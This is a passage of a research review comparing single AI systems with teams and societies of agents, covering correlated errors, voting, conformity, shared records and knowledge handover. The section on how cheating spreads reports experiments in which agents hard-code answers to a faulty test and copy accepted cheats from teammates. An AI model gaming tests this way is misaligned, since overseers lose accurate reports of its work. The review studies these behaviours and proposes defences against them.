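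Comparing the two cases doesn't show whether one strong system or a group is more capable, because the models and problems were different and an expert guided the search for one of the proofs.

### A test that would settle the question

A laboratory could settle much of the question by testing its best model on the same tasks, alone and in teams, at several computing budgets. Each budget would have to include every token the agents read or write, including the messages and repeated prompts that a team adds. The laboratory would record time separately, so that a faster team was not mistaken for a more capable one.

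Each side would also need a good strategy for spending its budget. The single agent should be able to think for longer, keep notes outside its context window, or make several attempts and choose among them. The team's designers should be able to choose its size and which agents talk to each other. The experimenters would have to settle both strategies on practice tasks first, since trying many designs on the final tasks would favour those that scored well by chance.

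The tasks should range from jobs that divide easily to ones where each step depends on the last, and some should be too long for one context window. With 20 tasks of one kind, a success rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 22 percentage points. With 400 tasks, the margin falls to about 5 points, which is small enough to detect differences like those recent studies report.

For harder problems, the laboratory could use mathematical questions that nobody has answered but whose proofs a computer can check. It might give 100 connected agents ten hours, another 100 agents the same time without communication, and a single agent 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. If the connected agents solved more problems than the isolated ones, the gain would come from sharing ideas and not just from making more attempts. If the single agent solved as many as the connected agents, their only advantage would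 be finishing sooner.

Running the test at several budgets matters because the winner could depend on the budget. A single agent might lead on a small budget but stop improving as the budget grows, allowing a team to overtake it. That would support the case for copies, at least on large problems. If the single agent stayed level or ahead at every budget, even on tasks that divide well, the case for one strong system would be much stronger.

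To test the case for a society, the laboratory would add a team of different models with the same computing budget as the team of copies. The mixed team would have to beat both the copies and its own strongest member working alone on the full budget.

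## Whether the agents' mistakes cancel out or spread

A team that votes can beat its strongest member only if its members go wrong on different questions. The French mathematician Condorcet worked out the ideal case in 1785. In Condorcet's jury theorem, an odd number n of voters choose between two answers. Each has the same chance p of being right, whatever the others choose. The chance that the majority is right is

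P = Σ C(n,k) p^k (1 − p)^(n−k), summed over k from (n+1)/2 to n

where k is the number of voters who are right and C(n,k) is the number of ways to pick k voters out of n. If each voter is right 60% of the time, a majority of three is right 65% of the time and a majority of 101 about 98%. If each is right only 40% of the time, the majority of 101 is right about 2% of the time.

The voters can differ in ability. According to *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026), the chance that the majority is right still approaches 100% as the group grows, provided that the voters are right more than half the time on average and their errors are independent.

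Copies of one model can break the independence condition even if they never communicate. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of being right on each question in the easy half of an exam and a 40% chance on each question in the other half, where each question has a tempting wrong answer. One copy scores 65% on average. A majority vote among 101 copies scores about 51%, because it removes the copies' random slips on the easy questions but makes their shared mistakes on the others almost certain.

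### How many independent votes a group is worth

A correlation r describes how far two voters' errors coincide. It is 0 if one voter's mistake tells nothing about the other's, and 1 if they always fail on the same questions. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, uses a formula from survey statistics to convert n correlated voters into an effective number of independent ones:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

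The formula comes from the variance of an average. If the voters are independent, the variance of their average vote is one voter's variance divided by n. Correlation multiplies this variance by 1 + (n − 1)r, so the group's average vote varies as much as that of n_eff independent voters.

With 1,000 agents and a correlation of 0.1, the effective number of independent agents is about 10. Adding agents can never raise it above 1/r, which is 10 here, so a million agents would do hardly better than a thousand. If each agent is right 60% of the time, a majority of about ten independent voters is right roughly three-quarters of the time, whereas a majority of 1,000 independent voters would almost never be wrong. Halving the correlation to 0.05 would help this group more than adding any number of agents, because it would double the limit to 20.

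### How often different models make the same mistakes

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models from different companies have different weaknesses, using answers from more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, with 71 models and four-option questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. On another, with 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

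Models agreed more often on wrong answers when they came from the same company or had the same underlying design. More accurate models also agreed more often on wrong answers, even after the researchers controlled for company and design. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend in 130 models, comparing only models from different developers at similar levels of ability. One possible reason is that the questions good models still miss tend to have an especially tempting wrong answer or a mistake in the answer key. If the trend continues, newer models will make fewer mistakes, but more of those mistakes will be the same across models.

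These figures cover only the cases in which both models are wrong, so they don't give the r in the formula. Two models could choose the same wrong answer whenever both fail and still rarely fail together. Kohli measured r directly in a panel of nine models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, from seven developers. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and Kohli counted an answer as correct if it matched the majority answer from 100 people.

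The nine judges had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes them equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. Their majority was right on 72.0% of 1,000 items, while Kohli's simulation of independent judges with the same individual error patterns scored about 94%. All nine were wrong on 51 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. The best single judge scored 71.8%, so the other eight added almost nothing. On two similar datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points.

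People often disagree about such sentences, so some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable readings. But the correlation was even higher (0.44) when the same judges had to choose the better of two answers and the correct choice was fixed in advance, so this can't be the whole explanation. Choosing judges from different developers also helped less than one might expect. In each of the three most similar pairs, the two judges came from different developers, and Claude and Gemini were the closest at 0.60. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.46.

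*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a similar result for knowledge questions. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best model alone scored 90.5%. When several models were wrong on a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, so voting often discarded a correct answer.

Averaging numerical estimates can cancel models' random errors, but it does little to reduce biases they share. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), 15 small models made rough estimates of unknown quantities. When copies of one model answered the same question, their deviations from that model's average were practically independent, so averaging many copies removed them. But each model also had a consistent bias on each question, and the biases of different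 models correlated at 0.83, or about 0.65 by measures less sensitive to extreme values. In three of four comparisons, averaging 14 or 15 models reduced the bias by 4% or less. If the biases had been independent, the average would have been nearly four times as accurate.

### The questions that every model gets wrong

The average correlation between pairs of models does not determine how often all the models in a group are wrong at once. Suppose three models are each wrong on half of all questions, and the errors of every pair have zero correlation. If the errors are fully independent, all three models are wrong on one question in eight. But the pairwise correlations can also be zero when either none or exactly two of the models are wrong on each question, in which case all three are never wrong together. They can also be zero when either one or all three are wrong on each question, and then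 all three are wrong on a quarter of the questions.

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) therefore measures β, the share of questions on which every model is wrong. A team that only chooses among its members' answers can be right on at most 1 − β of the questions, which is the ceiling Pappu and colleagues computed. This holds whether the team votes or uses a router, a program that sends each question to one model. Chen tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on 330 competition mathematics problems. All 67 were wrong on the same 17 problems, so β was 5.2% and the ceiling 94.8%. The β predicted from the correlations between pairs of models was only 2.3%. Because the measured β rests on just 17 problems, the true rate could plausibly lie between 3% and 8%.

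Even with this ceiling, a group can have a lot of room to improve on its best model. On a set of difficult exam questions, the best of 15 models scored 85.0%, while at least one model was right on 97.0%. Gaining those 12 points would require knowing which model to trust on each question. Chen tried four routers on an easier set, where the best model scored 92.3% and perfect choices would have scored 96.7%. The most successful router achieved 9% of the possible gain, which is indistinguishable from zero. Another router, itself a language model, sent every question to the best model.

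Comparisons with the best member are slightly unfair to groups, because the researchers used the answer key to identify the best model. Someone with a new kind of task may not know which model is best, and a vote protects against choosing a poor one. But a small trial on questions with known answers would often find a good model, and it costs less than running 15 models on every question. So for questions with a definite answer, these results favour one strong system over a vote.

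### Where variety helps

Variety can come from what the agents see as well as from how developers trained them. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) used one model three times to classify speakers in city council meetings, with different examples or a different part of the meeting each time. The three versions were right 84.7%, 85.2% and 86.7% of the time, and their majority vote was right 87.7% of the time. The gain over the best version was only one percentage point, but it shows that copies with different information can correct one another's mistakes.

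Chen also found that combining answers from a varied group of models works better than combining several answers from one model, provided the models in the group are about equally good. Otherwise, the weaker models' votes can hurt the group's performance more than their variety helps it.

A relay avoids this problem, because its members do not vote. Fang, Wei and Chen (2026), in *Harnessing the Wisdom of LLM Crowds Through Complementarity-Driven Iterative Collaboration*, built one from three models with about 14 billion parameters each: Qwen2.5, Phi4 and a small version of DeepSeek-R1. It works in four steps:

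1. All three models answer the question.
2. One of them acts as coordinator and lists the faults in each answer. An answer starts with a score of 1 and loses 0.1 for each fault, and the highest-scoring answer goes forward.
3. The system estimates from past performance which model is best at fixing the faults listed, and that model revises the answer.
4. The coordinator scores the revision. The relay stops if no faults remain or if the score has fallen, in which case it keeps the earlier answer.

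If one model understands the medicine in a dosage problem but writes faulty code, another can fix the code without solving the medical part. Together they can reach an answer that no member would have given alone, so the ceiling of 1 − β does not apply.

Across tests of programming, mathematics, general knowledge and chart-making, the relay averaged 87.8%. Its best member scored 77.1% with one answer and 81.6% when it combined three of its own answers. Combining one answer from each of the three models gave 84.3%. In mathematics, however, the relay barely beat the best member with three answers (90.0% to 89.9%), probably because that member was much better at mathematics than the others and gained little from them.

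The relay also used more computation. It needs at least six model calls (three answers and three reviews), while combining three answers from one model takes four. But Fang and colleagues also compared the relay with single models that reviewed their own work, and the relay did better with both groups of models they tried. Extra computation is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gain, though the comparison does not match computing budgets exactly.

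Another test from July 2026 separated the effect of variety from that of teamwork. Several models drafted solutions to problems in mathematics, science and economics, a critic revised each draft, and another model combined the revised drafts. When different models filled these roles, the team scored 0.64 for correct reasoning steps, compared with 0.54 for models working alone. Teams made up of copies of one model gained much less, even with extra copies. However, the mixed team used specialised models, some of which may simply have been better at parts of the test.

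### Creative work

Creative tasks have no single right answer, so a group can benefit from a suggestion that most of its members would not have made. *Multi-agent AI systems outperform human teams in creativity* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 4,541 ideas from teams of AI agents with 341 from human teams, on six tasks that ranged from reducing plastic waste to an imaginary "sorry pandemic". Five people rated each idea for novelty and usefulness without knowing its source, and the researchers multiplied the two ratings.

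The AI teams averaged 0.297 and the human teams 0.151, because the AI teams' ideas were more novel and about equally useful. But single agents, which supplied another 179 ideas, averaged between 0.253 and 0.306, so most of the advantage over people did not depend on the agents working in teams.

| Model | Single agent | Best kind of team |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.253 | 0.298 |
| o3, low reasoning effort | 0.289 | 0.345 |
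| o3, high reasoning effort | 0.306 | 0.345 |

The comparison favours the teams somewhat, since Hu and colleagues tried several kinds of discussion and used the best for each model. GPT-4.1 teams that rated their ideas without discussing them scored 0.212, less than a single agent. A good discussion method raised this by almost 0.1, and an analysis that adjusted for the number of tokens suggests that the gain did not come from the extra text. For o3 with high effort, the best and worst methods differed by only 0.023. Models that reason at length may already do some of this discussion internally, as the research on "societies of thought" suggests.

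The study provides less evidence about variety. Increasing GPT-4.1 teams from three agents to six did not make them more creative. Neither did giving the agents different personas (0.267 with different personas, 0.269 with none), apparently because personas do not give copies of the same model different knowledge.

### How agreement spreads

When agents can see one another's choices, their errors may become correlated even if they were independent at the start. *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2024) measured how strongly agents follow a majority when they have no reason to. Each agent began with one of two meaningless options, assigned at random. At each step, one agent saw all the others' current choices and chose again. The agents had no memory of earlier steps and were not told to agree.

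For nearly all of the ten models tested, the chance of choosing the first option followed the same curve:

P(m) = ½ [tanh(βm) + 1]

Here m is the share of agents holding the first option minus the share holding the second, and β is the model's "majority force", which is unrelated to Chen's β. If 30 of 50 agents hold the first option, m is 0.2. An agent with a majority force of 0 ignores this lead and chooses at random. With a force of 1 it picks the first option 60% of the time, and with a force of 4, 83% of the time. A small lead can then grow until all the agents agree.

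The same equation describes how atoms in a magnet line up, so the researchers could calculate when a group will agree. Below a force of 1, no lasting majority forms. Complete agreement within a reasonable time takes a force of about half the natural logarithm of the group's size, or 3.5 for 1,000 agents. The force usually weakens as a group grows, so each model has a limit on the size of group that can agree. The limit was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still agreed at 1,000, the largest group tested.

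In *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, 2026), De Marzo says the results, published in *Science Advances* in 2026, show that "a basic ingredient is in place", not that agents can already cooperate on complex tasks. Following the majority is useful when agents only need to pick the same option, such as a common file format, but harmful when they are supposed to judge independently, because 1,000 agents that copy the majority count as only one vote. *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* (Dolan, 2026) reports that two follow-up studies suggest agents also conform to wrong answers and unsafe values.

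Discussion can even produce a bias that no individual agent has. The research group NERDS (2026) describes an experiment in which randomly paired agents each chose a word and earned a reward if their words matched. Populations of agents with no preference of their own reliably settled on one particular word, and some settled on the word their members disliked. The population size at which the outcome became predictable ranged from two agents to around ten thousand, depending on the model and the words.

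Other evidence is more favourable to discussion. *Physics of Agents* (Zou, 2026) studied more than 10,000 communities of agents that exchanged messages and revised their opinions. Communication raised accuracy on mathematics questions because agents with the correct answer influenced the others most. On political statements, it often moved the group's opinion to the right. A correct mathematical argument is easier to recognise than to find, so an agent that hears one has good reason to change its mind. In De Marzo's experiment, agents saw only other agents' choices, not arguments that might have helped them resist the majority.

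### How cheating spreads

Agents can also copy methods that make their results look better than they are. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each agent once for every round it worked. Most ran on gpt-5.6-luna, an OpenAI model. Each received a programming problem in which one test had the wrong expected answer, so every correct program failed that test. An agent could submit a correct program anyway, report the faulty test, or break the instructions by writing code that recognised the test and returned the expected answer.

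Agents that worked alone cheated 7% of the time. In teams that shared a record of earlier submissions, 94% of agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked "accepted" also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Even when the record was still empty, 33% of team members cheated, mainly because their instructions said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted.

To find out what drove the copying, Vaid showed agents the same cheat with different labels. When the record marked the cheat as accepted, 96% copied it, and 68% still did when the record included a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance. The agents therefore seem to have treated acceptance partly as permission. But the cheat also showed them how to pass a test that honest work could not, which would explain why so many copied it even after the reversal.

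Vaid then placed one cheater in each of 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the work of six neighbours, and the record had no labels. When honest agents stayed silent, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the cheat to 30% three rounds later. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% of the time for other agents. The label experiments are better evidence of cause than this comparison because they changed one line at a time.

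The cheating habit did not always last. All 3,055 agents in the networks followed the rule on a second problem. Within a single conversation, though, 70% of agents cheated again on a new problem if they had seen a cheat accepted, compared with 32% of those that had not.

Whether cheating spread also depended heavily on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat, while seeing one accepted cheat raised GPT-4.1's rate of cheating from 9% to 86%. Cheating therefore does not always spread through a group. The experiments cover only programming problems with one faulty test, and most began with a cheat that Vaid planted. A team that measured its success with the same faulty tests would seem to improve as cheating spread, even though its programs were getting worse.

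### When checking by another agent helps

A second model can catch a false claim only if it does not make the same mistake. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, calculate how often two checkers both accept a false claim:

FA = p₁p₂ + r √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

where p₁ and p₂ are the rates at which each accepts false claims, and r is the correlation between their errors. If each checker accepts 20% of false claims and r is 0.36, both accept 9.8% of them. Reducing r to 0.26 lowers this to 8.2%, while keeping r at 0.36 and reducing each checker's error rate to 15% lowers it to 6.8%. A more accurate checker can therefore be worth more than one that is merely different.

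Gorbett and colleagues found much the same in 15 open models, reading each model's judgements from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate of shared mistakes fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method of reading the activity, the rate of shared mistakes rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

They also propose a way to catch some shared mistakes without an answer key. A developer asks both models whether 61 is smaller than 72 and, separately, whether it is larger. If both models answer yes to both questions, they must share an error. The check misses models that consistently give the same wrong answer.

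A checker also has trouble judging work that is better than its own. Kim, Garg and colleagues found that models acting as judges overrated weaker models, because the judges marked mistakes they shared with those models as correct. The judges underrated stronger models, because a judge that gets a question wrong itself marks the right answer as incorrect.

Checking works much better when the checker has evidence the agent did not have. A program can run code on hidden tests, and Lean can verify every step of a proof, so neither check depends on a model's opinion. Vaid recommends that a team accept work only after it passes hidden tests.

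The timing of a warning matters too. In one of Vaid's experiments, 61 of 80 agents cheated after seeing an unlabeled cheat. One warning from an honest agent in the team chat reduced that number to 12, and two warnings reduced it to 2. But once the record had marked the cheat as accepted, 82% cheated despite a warning. In the networks, warnings kept cheating at 12% after three rounds, compared with 30% without them. A warning had no clear effect when it was a note in the record instead of a message in the chat.

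Even an accurate checker may not stop agents from copying each other's cheats if the rejected work stays visible. In Vaid's study, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the record cheated. Removing rejected work from the record might help, though Vaid did not test this.

When no outside check exists, disagreement is a useful warning. Kohli's panel was right on 63% of items when its judges disagreed and 91% when they all agreed. A person could review the disputed items first, although 9% of the unanimous verdicts were also wrong. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) suggests setting the number of votes needed based on the measured correlations between agents' errors and how serious each kind of mistake is. A committee that approves security-critical code might need far more than a bare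 majority.

### Experiments that would settle the question

The equal-budget test of copies against a mixed team could also measure shared mistakes, if all the models were about equally accurate and each agent first answered alone. Researchers could then count how often two agents, or all of them, got the same question wrong. After that, the teams would either vote immediately or discuss the question before voting.

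The experimenters should count the correct answers that agents abandon during discussion separately from those they reach through it. If discussion mostly makes agents abandon correct answers, they should vote without discussing the problem first. If correct arguments usually win, as in Zou's mathematics communities, discussion can make a group more capable even when its members began with similar errors.

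Existing models have learned from much the same text, so comparing different companies' models may reveal little about how much models could differ. A better experiment would train several equally able models on separate data and measure the correlation between their mistakes again. By Kohli's formula, cutting the correlation among nine judges from 0.39 to 0.20 would raise their effective number from 2.2 to 3.5. If separate training achieved this and the mixed team then beat its best member, the case for a varied society would be much stronger. If the models still failed on the same questions, the mistakes would probably come from the questions themselves, and developers would do better to improve a single model.

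The last experiment would plant a mistake in a team's shared record and compare three checkers, which are a copy of the same model, a different model of equal accuracy, and a program with hidden tests. It would also vary whether the check comes before or after other agents see the mistake, and whether a rejected answer stays in the record. Researchers would need to run it with both ordinary errors and cheating, since an agent's reasons for copying a wrong fact may differ from its reasons for copying a forbidden shortcut.

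## Whether open societies of agents build on one another's discoveries

Agents can spread discoveries through a shared record, just as they can spread cheats. An agent builds on another's discovery when it uses the finding to get further or faster than it would have alone. In a designed team, an orchestrator can give each finding to the agent that needs it, but in an open society, agents have to come across the finding themselves and decide that it is worth using. Humans built up their culture this way, and the case for societies of agents rests on the assumption that agents can do the same.

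### Exam questions on MoltBook

*Autoreflection* (Lewis, 2026) describes OpenClaw, the software behind most of the agents in the early records of MoltBook, a social media platform for AI agents. OpenClaw wakes an agent on a schedule and loads text files that hold the agent's character and memories. The agent then browses, posts and replies.

In the Superminds Test of April 2026, Li and colleagues placed "probing agents" on the platform. These looked like ordinary members, but their posts carried tasks with known answers, and they did not steer the discussion that followed. The tasks came in three tiers, and success in each tier depends on the abilities that the tier below it tests:

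- **Joint reasoning.** A probing agent posts a question from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard problems from many fields. One asks what shape a sphere takes under a certain quadratic map. The society succeeds if the thread as a whole arrives at the correct answer.
- **Information synthesis.** The post contains a school arithmetic problem, and other probing agents supply the necessary facts in separate comments. One post asks for Ara's total basketball score over four years. The comments say that Ara plays 40 games a year and scores 21 points a game, so an agent that reads them all can work out 40 × 21 × 4 = 3,360.
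- **Basic interaction.** The post gives a number and a rule, such as counting up in twos. Each agent only has to read the latest number and write the next one.

In the threads, agents solved three of the 2,158 exam questions (0.14%). Many of the agents ran on GPT-5.2 or Claude Sonnet 4.6, which solved 7.0% and 15.7% on their own. But 98.4% of the posts received no comments, so on nearly every question there was no discussion to judge.

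On the 35 questions that did attract comments, the threads produced three correct answers, compared with seven from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and five from GPT-5.2. When Li and colleagues ran GPT-5.2 on the same questions for another part of the study, it got only three right. With so few questions and so much variation between runs, the comparison is weak evidence about whether agents reason better together or alone.

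Another language model rated 76.5% of the comments as superficial or irrelevant and found correct reasoning in only 3.6%. Li and colleagues removed the comments that stated an answer and gave the rest to nine models as hints. Three models improved, one scored the same and five got worse, but no score changed by more than four questions. One comment, on how squaring the coordinates distorts a shape, helped GPT-5.1 choose the correct option for the question about the sphere, which it had previously answered with "ellipsoid".

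The arithmetic problems separate ability from participation more clearly. Of 103 posts, 93 received no comments from ordinary members. On the other ten, 12 comments attempted the problem and 11 were correct, so agents that tried to combine the scattered facts nearly always succeeded. In the counting task, 35 of 50 posts got no reply, and only 6 of the 17 comments on the rest continued the sequence correctly. Counting is easier than the arithmetic, so a lack of ability probably did not cause those failures.

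The Superminds Test therefore found much more evidence that agents didn't interact than that they failed when reasoning together. It also tests what agents choose to focus on. A MoltBook agent gains nothing from solving a stranger's exam question, and a person scrolling through social media would probably ignore it too.

Ordinary posts seem to have drawn more replies than the probes did. The public dataset that Lewis used covers the platform's first twelve days and contains 290,251 posts and 1.8 million comments, or about six comments per post. That average may hide many posts with no comments, and the agents' habits may have changed by the time of the test, but the agents were clearly able to reply in large numbers. Their replies seldom grew into long exchanges, however. Li and colleagues found that posts with at least eight upvotes drew up to about ten different repliers, but that the threads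 averaged only about 1.5 levels deep.

Other analyses of agent societies also describe shallow interaction. *The Crowd in the Machine* (2026) reports a large study by Zerhoudi and colleagues, in which most agents never returned to their own threads and most comments had no argumentative connection to what they answered. *Topological collapse of higher-order interactions bottlenecks collective intelligence in AI agent societies* (2026) argues that how agents interact, rather than the individual model, limits what the society can do, because models that write well alone do not sustain a group discussion.

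More conversation might not be enough. *The Crowd in the Machine* also describes Silo-Bench, a set of tasks that split the necessary information among agents, so they must coordinate to succeed. Across more than 1,600 runs, agents built on leading models communicated actively but failed to turn their messages into a correct joint answer. On the hardest tasks, groups of fifty or more never succeeded.

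### How much of MoltBook people steer

An agent's owner can edit its files or tell it what to post, so people may be driving a lively exchange on MoltBook more than the agents are. Lewis therefore looked for agents whose machine signatures ruled out human control, and presents three as case studies. Some of the society's activity is the agents' own, but we can't tell how much from three selected cases.

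In the case studies, agents on MoltBook based a security check on the practice of Islamic scholars, who traditionally judge a report about Muhammad by the chain of people who passed it on. The agents trace where a memory or a downloadable skill came from before trusting it. They took the idea from human culture, however, so this is not an example of one agent improving on another's invention.

Human steering does little to weaken the main result of the Superminds Test, because hidden help from people would have produced more or better replies, and the test found hardly any. Human steering would matter much more if a study claimed that agents on such a platform had succeeded, since a person might have supplied the decisive idea.

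### SwarmWorld and the shared workshop

Researchers had built societies of agents before MoltBook, but mainly to see whether they would behave like people. Project Sid (2024) simulated hundreds of agents, up from 25 in the earlier virtual town, and let them interact for longer. Li and colleagues point out that researchers evaluated such societies on their scale, their realism or the behaviour of individual agents. None directly measured whether the group achieved more than its members could alone.

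SwarmWorld, which Pal, Wang and Buehler of MIT introduced in August 2026, makes that comparison with technology. Envisioning's encyclopedia entry *SwarmWorld* (2026) describes a simulated space containing materials and hundreds of initially identical agents. The agents can take only certain kinds of action, but within those limits they design artifacts and write their control programs. Each agent sees only its surroundings. What the agents build stays in place, so the world serves as a memory that any passing agent can read.

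The researchers test the artifacts by removing the agents from the world and simulating disturbances that the agents never encountered. Because the agents do not judge the results, a design that only looks good to other agents gains nothing. This avoids the trouble that Vaid's teams had with faulty tests.

Pal, Wang and Buehler compared these societies with agents that searched in isolation, keeping the best of many separate attempts. The societies developed a broader range of technologies, and the range held up better under disturbance. Isolated search remained competitive at producing the single strongest artifact. Downes (2026), a commentator on learning and technology, quotes the paper's conclusion that interaction helps most when agents must develop and maintain a whole set of technologies, and less when they only need "one record-setting object".

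The result resembles Chai's simulations, where adding agents improved coverage more than the best score. How much it shows about breadth depends on the baseline. Many isolated agents also produce many designs between them, so a fair test has to compare the society with everything they made, not only their best attempt. Resilience is harder to explain by the number of agents alone, because an artifact that other agents have maintained and repaired may be better than one its maker left behind.

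Agents usually began reusing a technology after seeing an artifact in the world, and less often after hearing about it from another agent. They could also inherit a control program by reading and rerunning it. A working program is more useful than a description because the next agent can test it before changing it. Explicit cultural mechanisms increased collaboration, but whether they also made the artifacts work better depended on the outcome measured and how long the society ran.

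The agents divided into explorers, builders, caretakers and coordinators without being assigned these roles. They changed roles as the society's technology matured. One plausible reason is that the work changes, since a world with few artifacts has little for a caretaker to do. According to Downes's quotations, the society formed lasting neighbourhoods around particular technologies, with a few local hubs and some agents that connected neighbourhoods to one another. This structure means each agent doesn't have to follow what hundreds of others are doing.

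### Searches in which agents use one another's results

In SwarmWorld, isolated agents could match the society's best single artifact, but connected agents outperformed isolated ones in *Agentic Swarms Discover Enhanchment of Fractional Chern Insulator Gaps* (2026), a physics study. The agents looked for conditions that would strengthen a fractional Chern insulator, an unusual state of matter that arises from the collective behaviour of electrons. Connected agents posted hypotheses and results for the others to read, while isolated agents worked on the same problem alone.

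In every campaign, the connected group reached each level of the target score hours before its isolated counterparts, some of which never reached it. Several agents held the group's record at different times. In most groups, agents were most often linked by citing one another's posts. The isolated agents worked longer and used more of their quota, so extra computation does not explain the group's lead. They tended to follow one line of search in small steps. Over 21 hours in one campaign, they set 52 successive records, raising the score from 1.26 to 3.20.

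In all but one of the groups, between 50% and 87% of the links occurred in the first two hours. The share was 47% in the remaining group, whose five agents kept working for 18 hours. Agents stopped when they ran out of quota, so the later decline in links does not mean that they had nothing left to learn from one another. The study is good evidence that agents can build on one another's results in a search with a reliable score, although it covers one problem and groups of up to a few dozen agents.

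*Frontier LLM Agents Voluntarily Communicate (Similar to Human Social Learning)* (Eichhorn, Schirmer and colleagues, 2026) examined whether agents would share results without being told to. Five copies of one model each had to predict the outputs of eight hidden mathematical functions. Each copy could try eight inputs per function and see the outputs. In one condition, all five had the same functions, but nobody told them. Their instructions mentioned a message board but didn't ask them to use it.

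The score for a function is 1/(1 + MSE), where MSE is the average squared error. Always guessing the function's average value scores 0.5, and perfect prediction scores 1. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 0.629 without the board and 0.943 with it. For a single function, that would mean the MSE fell from about 0.59 to 0.06. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra gained 0.113 and 0.104. The other ten models tested gained little or nothing, and several never posted.

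The content of the agents' messages mattered more than the number. Argon's agents wrote about as many messages as Sol's and fewer than Astra's, but in the run that Eichhorn and colleagues illustrate, they organised the work early. One agent asked the others to hold their queries until the first results came in, and they then chose inputs that complemented those results. Astra's agents shared data only after each had used seven of its eight queries. Copies of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 mostly found the board empty, solved the problem alone and posted a final summary. With 16 or more queries per function, no other copy read those summaries.

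Sharing also depended on whether the agents could use one another's data. With 16 queries per function, Sol's agents posted an average of 31.8 messages after first reading a peer's message when they had all eight functions in common, but only 7.7 when they had none. With 32 queries instead of 16, the board's benefit largely disappeared because the agents could learn nearly enough alone.

That pattern suggests that much of the gain came from pooling observations. Five agents with eight queries each can gather 40 observations of a function, and a single agent with 40 queries might have predicted it just as well. Eichhorn and colleagues did not run this comparison, so the experiment shows that Argon's group beat isolated copies of Argon, but not that it would beat one agent with all the group's information.

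A study by Jha, Kleiman-Weiner and Jaques, which Eichhorn and colleagues summarise, gave agents the same token budget for learning and working. The agents could improve their own written instructions or copy their peers' skill files. Copying helped one model find useful skills sooner and let another search less on its own, but neither model clearly outperformed agents that learned independently.

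### Passing knowledge from one agent to the next

A society of agents can accumulate discoveries only if it keeps them after the agents that made them stop running. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, measured how much knowledge survives, using 56 small text worlds with hidden rules. In one world, an agent sees two dials, two buttons and four lamps. It has to discover by trial and error that two of the lamps show how to set the dials, and that one button starts a timed operation and the other completes it. An agent's run, called a life, ends when the agent reaches the goal, runs out of moves or breaks a rule that stops everything.

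In one arrangement, a single agent played eight lives and remembered them all. In another, eight agents played one life each, and each left the next a note of at most 300 characters. The starting situation changed every time, so only the rules were worth passing on, not a sequence of moves. The rules could fit in 300 characters, since every model succeeded almost every time when given a note of that length written by the designer.

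All six models learned less in the chain than as a single agent. After eight generations, the chain did about as well as a single agent did after two and a half to four lives, depending on the model. The chain failed to pass on between 19% and 48% of what a single agent gained from its experience.

Two further arrangements show where the loss occurs. In the first, each agent still received a 300-character note, but the note's writer could read the complete record of all earlier lives. In the second, each new agent received the record itself. The scores below are for GPT-6.1 Sol on the ten worlds where its chain lost the most, averaged over the last four lives.

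| Arrangement | Score out of 5 |
|---|---|
| Each note based on the previous note and one life | 1.65 |
| Each note based on the full record | 3.47 |
| Full record instead of a note | 4.29 |
| One agent throughout | 4.24 |

Replacing the agent caused none of the ordinary chain's 2.59-point loss relative to the single agent. Writing summaries of summaries accounts for 1.82 points, or 70% of the loss, squeezing the record into a short note for 0.82, and the change of agent for −0.05.

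A rule that takes several lives to recognise starts as observations that mean little on their own. The first agent leaves them out of its notes because it can't tell that they matter, so no later agent can put them together. GPT-6.1 Sol's chain kept conclusions well but rarely reached new ones. When a fact was correct in one note, it was also correct in the next 89% of the time, but a missing fact appeared in the next note only 14% of the time. In worlds that this model could solve within two lives, the loss was almost zero.

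Asking the writer to revise the old note or to list what it had confirmed hardly helped, but lengthening the note to 1,500 characters raised the ordinary chain's score on the same ten worlds from 1.65 to 3.83. Liu recommends keeping the raw record and writing each new summary from it. Similarly, Wen and colleagues found that sharing among copies of Claude worked best when every agent had all the findings as files.

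The experiment gives little evidence that a chain of agents outperforms one agent with a good memory. Even with the full record, the GPT-6.1 Sol chain only matched its single agent, and the GPT-6 Astra chain scored about half a point higher than its single agent, a difference barely large enough to rule out chance. A chain is more useful when the work does not fit in one agent's context window, or when many agents add to the record at once.

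People did better in the experiment that Liu based the design on. Chains of players who left messages about unfamiliar video games learned about as fast as individuals with unlimited lives. But those games may have been easier to understand in a life or two, so it is too early to say that people pass on knowledge better than models do.

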